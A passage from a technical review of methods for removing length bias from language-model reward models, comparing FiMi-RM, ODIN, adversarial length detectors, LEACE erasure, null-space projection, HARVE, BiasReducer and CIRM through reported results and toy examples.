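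The small network doesn't take the prompt as input, however, so the curve pools responses to different questions. Preference data leave a constant in the reward undetermined for each prompt, and differences between these constants can bend the curve. If prompts that call for long answers have lower constants, the curve flattens even though each extra token adds the same amount within each prompt. Plotting a separate curve for each prompt's responses would show whether this explains the flattening. If those curves also flattened, the hidden state would have to contain a direction that levels off with length.

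Zhao and colleagues also replaced the small network with alternatives, some of them simpler. The table shows length-controlled win rates when each reward model, built on Qwen2.5-7B, picks the best of eight responses.

| Correction | Win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 638 |
| Fixed penalty per token | 69.2% | 620 |
| Two heads | 71.4% | 512 |
| FiMi-RM with a straight line | 71.7% | 501 |
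| FiMi-RM with a polynomial | 67.1% | 722 |
| FiMi-RM with a plain multi-layer network | 71.4% | 550 |
| FiMi-RM with a convolutional network | 71.2% | 516 |
| FiMi-RM as published | 72.6% | 543 |

The straight-line version is informative about length heads. Correlation ignores scale and offset, so for any nonzero slope a,

|ρ(r, aL + b)| = |ρ(r, L)|.

The fitted values of a and b make no difference, and the penalty is exactly the one that *ODIN* places on its quality head. This version is therefore a single-head reward model with the decorrelation term from *ODIN*, and it did as well as the two-head model. This suggests that most of the benefit of the two-head design may come from the penalty on the quality head, with little need for a second head to absorb length. Zhao and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and the comparison is not fully controlled, because only the single-head version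 had a warm-up stage.

The published curve gained 0.9 points over the straight line. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, so a win rate of 72% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Comparing methods on the same instructions reduces this error somewhat. However, two other flexible networks did slightly worse than the straight line. These win rates alone are weak evidence that the curve matters.

The lengths of the selected responses are more persuasive. Zhao and colleagues found that the two-head model mainly shifted selection from very long responses to medium ones, whereas FiMi-RM selected more short ones. A straight-line penalty can miss a preference for medium lengths. FiMi-RM's advantage was also larger when they used the reward models to label data for direct preference optimization. On Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM gave a length-controlled win rate of 62.2% and an average response length of 174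 tokens, compared with 58.9% and 244 tokens for the two-head model.

Post-hoc reward calibration, a method by Huang and colleagues (2025) that Zhao and colleagues describe, subtracts a curve from the scores without retraining. For each response, it fits a regression line to the scores of other responses of similar length and treats the fitted value as the part of the score that is due to length. Suppose scores rise by 1 point over the first 100 tokens and then stay level. The fitted value is 0.6 points at 60 tokens and 1 point at 300 tokens, so subtracting it removes both the rise and the bend.

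Zhao and colleagues list calibration among the methods that assume a linear relation. But each line it fits covers only a narrow range of lengths, so together the lines can follow a curve. Calibration doesn't change the reward model's weights or hidden states, so its success can be evidence about the shape of length's effect on reward, but not about how the model encodes length. If the neighbouring responses answer other prompts, the constants for those prompts also distort the estimate, as they can with FiMi-RM.

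### Hiding length from a detector

Li and colleagues apply the constraint to the hidden state itself. Their length detector is a two-layer classifier that receives the difference between the final hidden states of the chosen and the rejected response. The classifier learns to tell which response is longer, while the reward model learns to rank the pair correctly and to give the classifier as little information about length as possible.

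The penalty for a pair is the log-probability that the classifier gives to the true answer, minus the average log-probability it gives, from the same hidden states, to the answers for all pairs in the batch. Suppose the chosen response is longer in half of the pairs and the classifier gives the true answer a probability of 0.9. The penalty is then

log 0.9 − ½(log 0.9 + log 0.1) ≈ 1.10.

If the classifier can only answer 0.5 every time, the penalty is zero. A factor λ sets its weight relative to the ranking loss. (As printed, the formula has the opposite sign, which would reward the reward model for revealing length, but the surrounding text makes the intention clear.)

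This penalty estimates mutual information, a measure of dependence that is zero only if two quantities are independent, so it covers nonlinear relations as well as linear ones. The score is computed from the hidden state, so it cannot contain more information about length than the hidden state does. If the difference between two hidden states contained no information about which response is longer, the gap between their scores could not contain any either.

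In practice, the guarantee depends on the classifier. Li and colleagues note that the estimate becomes more accurate as the classifier improves. If the classifier misses a pattern, the penalty is low even though the pattern remains in the hidden state. Li and colleagues do not report a direct check, which would be to freeze the finished reward model and train a new classifier on its hidden states.

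On RM-Bench, a test set for reward models, the Pearson correlation between score and length fell from 0.533 with ordinary training to 0.468. The share of the variance in the score that length accounted for fell only from 28% to 22%. The straight-line penalty in *ODIN* removed nearly all of this share on that paper's own test data.

The more general penalty may look weaker here because its classifier only compares answers to the same prompt. The RM-Bench correlation pools all responses, so it also includes comparisons between answers to different prompts. Li and colleagues could therefore have removed much of the length preference within pairs without changing the pooled correlation much.

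Accuracy on different kinds of pair is a better guide. The correct response is plainer in style and often shorter than the wrong one in RM-Bench's hard pairs, and more elaborate and often longer in its easy pairs. Raising λ from 1 to 10 increased the reward model's accuracy on hard pairs from 47.9% to 64.4% and reduced it on easy pairs from 88.9% to 74.9%, so the gap shrank from 41 points to 10.5. A strong enough penalty can thus remove most of the preference for the more elaborate response, even though the classifier's only target was length.

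Li and colleagues report that accuracy on RewardBench dropped significantly at λ = 10, while the overall RM-Bench score rose slightly, from 69.4 to 70.2. They chose λ = 1 for their main experiments, so the correlation of 0.468 reflects a compromise, and the method may be able to remove more of it.

None of these results shows that removing length requires a non-linear detector. Li and colleagues compared two inputs for the classifier, the difference between the hidden states and the two states side by side, but did not compare the two-layer classifier with a linear one. If a linear classifier had worked equally well, that would suggest that training could find and suppress the relevant information without a non-linear detector.

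### A length bias from data with shorter winners

The correlation of 0.533 is surprising given the training data. Li and colleagues used 80,000 Skywork preference pairs, in which chosen responses were on average 84 tokens shorter than rejected ones (623 tokens versus 707, including the shared prompt). They conclude that ordinary preference training tends to make reward models favor longer responses, even when the data contain no explicit preference for length.

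The averages do not establish that. Suppose that in nine pairs out of ten the chosen response is 20 tokens longer, and in the tenth it is 1,024 tokens shorter. Chosen responses are then 84 tokens shorter on average, but picking the longer response would still be right 90% of the time. Li and colleagues do not report how often the longer response is chosen, which matters more for the ranking loss than the average lengths.

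The bias could also have come from the starting model. Li and colleagues began with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained on preferences, so its hidden states may have linked length with good answers before reward training. Another possibility is that the correlation lies mostly between prompts, which the preference data don't directly control. Fein and colleagues found this pattern in their five reward models. Repeating the training from a base model and measuring the correlation within prompts would help separate these explanations.

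### How much preference for length should remain?

Several of these methods are meant to make the reward unrelated to length. Bu and colleagues object that people sometimes want a longer answer. They argue that a request to explain something "like I'm five" needs detail, while a question about what makes garlic spicy needs a direct reply. A correction that treats both alike will misjudge one of them. They think this is why balancing and the two-head design lose accuracy.

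The main evidence for ALBM is weaker than the argument for it. The paper reports results for "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" data, but it counts a pair as length-sensitive if annotators chose the longer answer, whatever the question was. Two pairs with the same question can therefore fall into different groups. The results show that ALBM makes a different trade-off between two kinds of error, but not that it recognises which questions need long answers.

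A second test, by Bu and colleagues, comes closer. They took forum questions from four categories, including cooking and legal advice. They lengthened the preferred answer and shortened the other, then did the reverse, and measured how much the reward model's accuracy changed. Across the categories, the size of this change followed the correlation between human ratings and length more closely for ALBM than for the other reward models. But four categories are few, and the human ratings may contain the same bias towards long text that the correction is meant to remove.

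Zhao and colleagues also doubt that zero is the right correlation, but they defend aiming for it on their data. FiMi-RM lowered accuracy on pairs with a longer winner from 80.7% to 73.6% on Qwen2.5-7B, but they point out that a model ranking by length alone would score 100% on those pairs. The ranking loss rose from 0.530 to 0.566 during the last stage, which they attribute to the model no longer using this shortcut. The loss would also rise if training had removed a legitimate reason to prefer the longer response, so we can't tell from the loss which explanation is right.

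Win rates that aren't adjusted for length are more useful here, because the adjustment discounts any benefit of a fuller answer. In experiments with direct preference optimization on Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM raised the unadjusted win rate from 61.7% to 67.3% while making responses 31% shorter. GPT-4, the judge, favored the shorter responses more often despite any useful detail they had lost.

Bu and colleagues got different results on WebGPT, whose open-ended questions often need explanation. They used GPT-4o to compare each policy with one trained on the ordinary reward. The policy from balanced data won 25% of the comparisons and lost 45%, the two-head policy won 28% and lost 31%, and the ALBM policy won 37% and lost 28%. The ALBM policy's answers averaged 228 tokens, longer than those of the other two corrected policies but shorter than the 261 tokens under the ordinary reward.

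## Can length be erased from what the reward head reads?

When developers discard the length head in *ODIN*, they remove about four thousand weights and leave the rest of the reward model unchanged. The transformer still computes the same final hidden state, including the length signal that training strengthened for the length head. Only the quality head's weights keep that signal out of the reward, and further training can change them.

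A single update can make the quality head reward length in the toy model whose two coordinates are length (in hundreds of tokens) and quality. Suppose the head starts at (0, 1), so it ignores length. A new preference pair contains two equally good responses, and the chosen one is 100 tokens longer. Their scores are equal, so the ranking loss pushes the head along (1, 0) with strength 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the head becomes (0.05, 1), and each extra 100 tokens now adds 0.05 to the score. If the longer response wins 66% of such pairs, the length weight keeps growing until it reaches 0.66.

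This matters only if someone trains the reward model again. Developers may do so when they collect new preferences, or they may fit new heads to an existing transformer, as Wang and colleagues did for ArmoRM. *ODIN* does not report a direct test, which would freeze the two-head model's transformer, fit a new single head to ordinary preference pairs and measure that head's length bias.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied image classifiers that had learned to rely on a misleading cue. In one dataset, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, so an ordinary classifier relies on the background and often misclassifies birds shown against the other one. They froze the network and retrained only its last layer on a small set in which the background did not predict the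 bird. Accuracy on the hardest group rose to about the level of methods designed for this problem. The network's final features therefore contained information about both the bird and the background, and the last layer determined how much each one counted. In a reward model, retraining the last layer on preferences that favor length could have the opposite effect and make the reward depend more on length.

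### Protecting every linear head at once

A more durable remedy changes the hidden state. For any head w and token count L,

Cov(w·h, L) = w·Cov(h, L).

The vector c = Cov(h, L) lists how each coordinate of the hidden state h covaries with length L. The length loss in *ODIN* pushes w·c towards zero for one particular head w. If c is zero, w·c is zero for every head, including any trained later.

*LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure; Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula that makes c zero with the smallest possible change to the hidden states. No weighted sum of the coordinates then predicts length with lower squared error than always guessing the average. Later work such as *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) also characterizes perfect linear erasure by zero covariance.

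The formula has two versions. The "oracle" version uses the true value of the quantity to erase:

h′ = h − (c / Var(L))·(L − mean of L).

Each coordinate is thus replaced by its residual from a regression on length, plus a constant. The true value is often unavailable when a model is in use, but anyone can count tokens. Applying a head w to h′ gives

w·h′ = r − (Cov(r, L) / Var(L))·(L − mean of L),

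which is the ordinary score minus a least-squares line in length. An earlier section derived the same expression for the ideal quality head in *ODIN*. For one fixed head, then, oracle erasure, a fitted length penalty and a perfectly trained length head all give the same reward, up to a constant. Erasure differs from the other two only in protecting other heads as well.

The standard version of LEACE does not need the token count, because it predicts length from the hidden state with the best linear probe. It then removes from each coordinate whatever covaries with that prediction. For a single quantity such as length, this removes one dimension. Unlike the null-space projection from the first section, LEACE can read length along one direction and subtract along another.

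In the toy model, the first coordinate is length plus quality and the second is quality alone. Length and quality are each +1 or −1, in all four combinations, and the reward head has weights (1, 0).

| Length | Quality | h | Original score | Project out (1, 0) | Project out (1, −1) | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (2, 1) | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | (0, −1) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
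| −1 | +1 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | (−2, −1) | −2 | 0 | −1.5 | −1 |

As in the first section, one projection destroys the score and the other leaves half of the length effect. LEACE computes length as the first coordinate minus the second and subtracts it from the first coordinate only, which leaves a score equal to quality.

LEACE works this well in the example because quality there is unrelated to length. If longer responses are better on average, LEACE also removes the part of quality that rises with length. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) examines SPLINCE, a variant that also keeps the covariance between the hidden state and a task label the same. For a reward model, the label could be human ratings of quality, but if raters favor length, SPLINCE would preserve that bias too.

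### Where the guarantee ends

The covariance c depends on the responses used to compute it. LEACE makes it zero on those responses, but a policy trained against the reward may write text in which length correlates with other features, and c can be nonzero there.

The choice between pooled and within-prompt covariance also matters. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes erasure over a whole dataset from erasure within each group of a task, and for a reward model the natural groups are prompts. Erasure based on pooled data can leave a length preference within prompts, as in the earlier example where the longer response always scored a point higher although the pooled correlation was almost zero. To target within-prompt comparisons, researchers can subtract each prompt's average from the hidden states and token counts before computing c. After erasure, the within-prompt covariance then averages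 zero across prompts, though it may still be positive or negative for individual prompts.

Zero covariance also allows a coordinate to depend on length along a curve, as when length contributes 1, 2 and 1 points in the three-coordinate toy model. LEACE does not change a coordinate with those values, so a head with a positive weight on it still favors 200-token responses. Researchers can extend the erasure to several functions of length, such as L, its square and its logarithm, but this removes up to one dimension for each and covers only the functions they choose.

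*Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that even with just two lengths and equal group averages, a linear head can still rank one length above the other more often than not. For example, suppose that on four prompts the long response scores 1, 1, 1 and −3 points relative to the short one. The average difference is zero, so the covariance between score and length is zero, but the long response scores higher on three of the four prompts. This matters for best-of-N selection, which uses only the order of the scores.

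Finally, the guarantee applies only to the transformer as it was when c was computed. If developers resume training, the hidden states change and c has to be computed again. Keeping the erasure step in place during training doesn't solve this, because the step blocks only one dimension out of about four thousand. Gradients still flow through the others, so the transformer can learn to represent length there.

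### Projecting length out of five reward models

Fein and colleagues use plain null-space projection to remove the difference between the average hidden states of verbose and concise math solutions. On the data used to build the projection, this makes the two averages equal, so the hidden state has zero covariance with the verbose/concise label, which is the condition for linear erasure. Unlike LEACE, the method does not minimize what else changes.

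The table shows how often each reward model preferred a correct math solution to a wrong one, and summarizes its scores on RewardBench 2, whose prompts and responses were not used to build the direction. Each cell gives the value before and after the projection.

| Reward model | Accuracy, concise solutions | Accuracy, verbose solutions | Rank correlation with length, RewardBench 2 | Accuracy, RewardBench 2 |
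|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% | 0.611 → 0.067 | 26.4% → 24.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% | 0.369 → 0.441 | 79.8% → 77.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% | 0.267 → 0.305 | 89.4% → 89.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% | 0.296 → 0.305 | 85.4% → 85.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% | 0.465 → 0.496 | 69.8% → 69.0% |

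The math results are good evidence that the projection works on the kind of text it was built from. In AllenAI-Llama-8B, the gap between concise and verbose solutions shrinks from 25 points to 6.4, and accuracy on concise solutions does not fall. Skywork-Llama-8B is the exception among the newer models. Its gap shrinks only from 7.5 points to 5.5.

DeBERTa had a strong preference for length, and its correlation falls the most after the projection. But it is a poor test of whether a model can still judge quality afterwards, because it had almost no ability to judge these answers to begin with. RewardBench 2 mostly involves picking the best of four responses, so guessing scores about 25%, and DeBERTa scored close to that before the projection. On the math problems, it did no better than chance on concise solutions before the projection and slightly worse than chance on both kinds of solution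 afterwards.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues tested whether the loss stayed within 5 percentage points, and it did. That margin is generous, since they note that the five best models on the leaderboard are only about 5 points apart. AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 1.9 points, and the average difference between its scores for chosen and rejected responses shrank from 2.81 to 2.49. Fein and colleagues consider such narrowing consistent with removing spurious correlations, but losing part of the quality signal would also cause it, and the drop in accuracy makes that explanation hard to dismiss for this model.

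### Did the newer models overcorrect?

The correlation between score and length rose in all four newer models, although the projection was supposed to remove length. Fein and colleagues' explanation is that the projection corrected an overcorrection. Developers had trained these models to avoid length bias, and the models ended up penalizing verbosity. Removing that penalty raises the scores of long responses, which increases the correlation.

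The math results support this. All four models were less accurate when the correct solution was verbose, and the projection narrowed that gap in each. But the rise on RewardBench 2 is little evidence that the new scores are fairer. The direction also tracks length on those responses, as an earlier section described, so removing a penalty along it had to favor the longer ones.

A model that penalizes length can still have an initial correlation of 0.369 with length, because that correlation pools all prompts. It would be positive if prompts that need long answers received higher scores, or if better responses tended to be longer. Correlations within prompts are more informative. On open-ended AlpacaEval instructions, AllenAI-Llama-8B had an average within-prompt correlation of −0.061, which fits a mild penalty. The three Skywork models had positive averages, between 0.065 and 0.134. Longer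 answers may deserve some of that advantage, but the result suggests that the Skywork penalty applies to padded math solutions and perhaps not to longer answers in general. "Overcorrection" is a plausible description of AllenAI-Llama-8B, but whether it fits the Skywork models depends on the kind of text.

### Choosing the best of 64 responses

Best-of-N selection tests reward models on the kind of comparison that matters when they are used. Fein and colleagues had a small Llama model write 64 responses to each prompt, then selected the one each reward model scored highest. For this test, they built new length directions from prompts kept separate from the 512 AlpacaEval instructions and 807 math problems in the evaluation. They compared the projection with Huang and colleagues' post-hoc calibration, which fits a curve of score against length and subtracts it from the scores. The table gives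 the average within-prompt correlation between score and length.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval, original | Projection | Calibration | GSM8K, original | Projection | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 0.297 | −0.005 | 0.015 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 0.030 | 0.001 | 0.146 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | −0.065 | 0.022 | −0.007 | 0.112 |
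| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | −0.138 | −0.005 | −0.008 | 0.134 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | −0.228 | −0.024 | −0.013 | 0.074 |
| Average size | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.076 | 0.007 | 0.096 |

The projection brings the average size of the correlation close to zero on both datasets. On GSM8K, DeBERTa accounts for about 85% of the reduction, because the other four models had almost no correlation to remove.

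Calibration, the correction from the first section, nearly eliminated the pooled correlation on AlpacaEval but left most within-prompt correlations negative. On GSM8K, it made the within-prompt correlations positive for all five models. Differences between prompts would explain the opposite signs. Hard math problems probably draw longer answers with lower scores, so scores fall with length in the pooled fit, and calibration adds points to long answers to compensate. On AlpacaEval, instructions that call for longer answers may receive higher scores, in which case calibration subtracts too much from long answers. The projection avoids this on AlpacaEval because its direction comes from comparing long and short responses to the same instruction, which cancels out whatever those responses have in common.

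Better correlations brought only small gains in quality. On GSM8K, the projection raised the share of selected answers that were correct from 62.1% to 62.8%, while calibration lowered it to 61.2%. The projection's average gain came entirely from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. No other model moved by more than 0.2 points.

Fein and colleagues used length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval to compare responses selected by the edited and unedited reward models. With the projection, the win rate was 51.5% to 54.4% on four models, but only 46.2% on AllenAI-Llama-8B, significantly below the 50% expected if the edit made no difference. The edit had reduced that model's correlation with length, from −0.061 to −0.011, so it succeeded by that measure, but the selected responses were worse. The removed direction probably carried useful information besides length.

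### What leaves along with length

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe is likely to use other features correlated with the concept, even when the concept's own features would be enough to classify every example correctly. Removing the probe's direction then fails to remove the concept completely, and in the worst case it destroys the features the main task needs.

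A small example shows both failures. Each response has coordinates (length, quality), and the longer responses happen to be better. The long responses are at (1, 1) and (1, 2), and the short ones are at (−1, −1) and (−1, −2). Length alone separates the groups, but a classifier that maximizes the gap between them chooses the direction (1, 1), because quality widens the gap. Projecting out this direction moves the long responses to (0, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5), and the short ones to (0, 0) and (0.5, −0.5). The quality coordinates shrink from 1, 2, −1 and −2 to 0, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The groups' average length coordinates still differ, but the difference has the opposite sign.

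LEACE is guaranteed to remove all linear information about length from the data used to fit it, but it also removes information about quality that correlates with length. Data in which only length varies would help, but they are hard to make, as an earlier section described.

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) provides an unintended test of what a length direction contains. Its benchmark contains legal and policy questions for which attorneys drafted or revised good answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer to include one flaw, such as a fake authority or a missing caveat, while keeping its length and structure. The flawed answers had 1% more words on average.

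They also computed what they call a style direction, which is much like a length direction, by contrasting the hidden states of the longest quarter of a set of good answers with those of the shortest quarter. Because the good and flawed answers are about equally long, removing only length should hardly affect which of them a reward model prefers. But in the categories the researchers had targeted for repair, removing this direction lowered the accuracy of a 1.8-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model by 15.4 points and raised that of a 3-billion-parameter Llama-based model by 8.6 points. The direction clearly contained information other than length, and the reward heads were using it, which helped the InternLM2 model's accuracy and hurt the Llama-based model's.

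Liu, Bo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different method. Within a pair of answers, the difference along the style direction had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the difference in token count, so they argue that the direction captures style and elaboration rather than literal length. This evidence is weaker because they had matched the answers for length. When length hardly varies, even a good measure of it will correlate weakly with the small differences that remain.

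### Removing several directions from the reward head

HARVE itself edits the reward head and leaves the hidden states unchanged. For each of three or four kinds of flaw, the method collects pairs in which the reward model wrongly prefers the flawed answer, and averages the difference between their hidden states. It then subtracts from the head its component in the space that these directions span:

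w_new = w − αPw,

where P projects onto that space. With α = 1, this has the same effect on scores as projecting the directions out of the hidden state. Liu, Bo and colleagues chose values between 1.1 and 2.5. At 2.5, the head's component in that space is not removed but reversed, and ends up 1.5 times its original size. The edited reward then penalizes features that it used to reward, which is a different operation from erasure.

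Across eight reward models, the edit raised accuracy on the targeted flaws by an average of 21.1 points. The authors conclude that reward hacking, the exploitation of a reward model's errors, occupies several interacting directions. As evidence, they split each flaw direction into a part along the style direction and a part perpendicular to it. Removing only the style part lowered average accuracy on the targeted flaws by 0.8 points, and removing only the perpendicular part raised it by 5.3, but removing the full direction raised it by 16.7.

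The features need not interact to produce this pattern. Suppose a flawed answer leads by 1.5 points, and style and the flaw each contribute 1 point to its score. Removing either one leaves it ahead by 0.5 points, and removing both puts it behind by 0.5. The effects on the score add up, but accuracy changes only when the order flips. HARVE also targets several kinds of flaw, so its use of several directions is weak evidence of how many are needed for a single feature such as length.

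Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, edit the head for length more directly. They train a sparse autoencoder with one unit assigned to each of seven attributes, including length and verbosity, and compute the covariance C between the hidden state and each unit's activation. The edit is

w_new = w − λ·(w·C / C·C)·C.

With λ = 1, the head becomes perpendicular to C, so its score no longer covaries with the length unit on the data used to compute C. This is the condition behind LEACE, applied to one head. Like null-space projection, however, the method subtracts along C itself, which would erase the whole score in the table of four responses above. Liu, Miao and colleagues limit this damage by choosing λ for each attribute so that validation accuracy stays within a fixed tolerance, so the chosen λ may not bring the covariance to zero.

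They also tried the autoencoder's decoder vector, the direction in which a unit contributes to the reconstructed hidden state. Averaged over five reward models, with one edit per test, it improved accuracy on three bias tests by only 0.4 to 0.6 points, compared with 6.0 to 15.7 for the covariance direction. An isolated feature direction apparently misses most of what makes the score vary with an attribute. The covariance direction includes everything that tends to change with the attribute, so it is more effective but less specific.

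The largest gain came on 1,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people had preferred the shorter response and the longer one had at least as much formatting. Combining several edits raised average accuracy on these pairs from 32.8% to 50.8%. A model that always picked the shorter response would score 100% on them, so the gain could come from removing a bias toward longer responses or from adding a bias toward shorter ones.

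Results from policies trained with an edited reward model are more reassuring. One policy's responses averaged 331 words with the original reward and 285 with the edited one, and Claude Sonnet 5's quality rating rose slightly, from 4.29 to 4.53 out of 10. For a second policy, average length fell from 318 words to 291 and quality stayed the same. Since the edited model combined corrections for several attributes, we can't tell how much the length correction contributed.

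### Fixing individual neurons

The methods described so far act on the last layer. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) introduces CIRM, which acts inside the transformer. CIRM measures every neuron's activation at the last token of 500 examples and selects the neurons with the strongest positive and negative rank correlations with length. When the reward model scores a new response, CIRM replaces each selected neuron's activation with its median. Each selected neuron then has the same activation for every response, so it can't pass on differences in length. CIRM treats four other features, such as bold text and exclamation marks, in the same way.

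The intervention made one of the two edited reward models choose longer responses less often, but not the other. Each model labeled sampled responses as chosen or rejected, before and after the intervention. With GRM, a model of 2 billion parameters, the share of pairs in which the chosen response was longer fell from 54.9% to 51.7%. With the larger FsfairX model, it was 63.2% before and 63.4% after. FsfairX's accuracy on RewardBench pairs in which the better response was shorter rose by only 0.1 points. A fixed penalty per character lowered the shares to 25.7% for GRM and 41.1% for FsfairX, so the labels could easily be changed, but the penalty overcorrected and made both models favor shorter responses.

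Shinoda and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of neurons they fixed. For length, they fixed 10,000 neurons in GRM but only 1,000 of the 2.2 million in FsfairX, based on a search using a validation set. Length information may also still reach the reward head in FsfairX through neurons they didn't fix, if many neurons carry similar information.

Most of the neurons associated with length were in early layers, in the part of the attention mechanism that determines which earlier tokens the last token draws on. Finding thousands of these neurons is consistent with a single length direction, because the value along a direction in the final hidden state is a weighted sum of coordinates, and each coordinate can depend on thousands of neurons in earlier layers. CIRM therefore gives evidence about where the model computes length-related signals, but can't show whether they lie along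 one direction or several at the last layer.

### When the detector fails but the information remains

Another option is to train the transformer until a classifier can no longer find length in its hidden states, as Li and colleagues do with their length detector. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) tested this kind of training on tweets. An encoder learned to represent each tweet for a task such as predicting sentiment, and to keep a second network, the adversary, from recovering the writer's race, gender or age from the encoding.

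Even when the adversary's accuracy had fallen to chance, a new classifier trained on the finished encodings recovered the attribute substantially better than chance. The encoder is trained only against the current adversary, and it can lower that adversary's accuracy by changing how it represents the attribute. Once training stops, the encodings are fixed, so a new classifier has time to learn the remaining representation.

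A length detector that performs at chance during reward training is weak evidence of erasure. To test for erasure, researchers would have to freeze the finished reward model and train new linear and non-linear detectors on responses to the same prompt. If only the non-linear detector succeeded, the current reward head could still use the remaining length information, because a linear head can read a direction that encodes a curved function of length.
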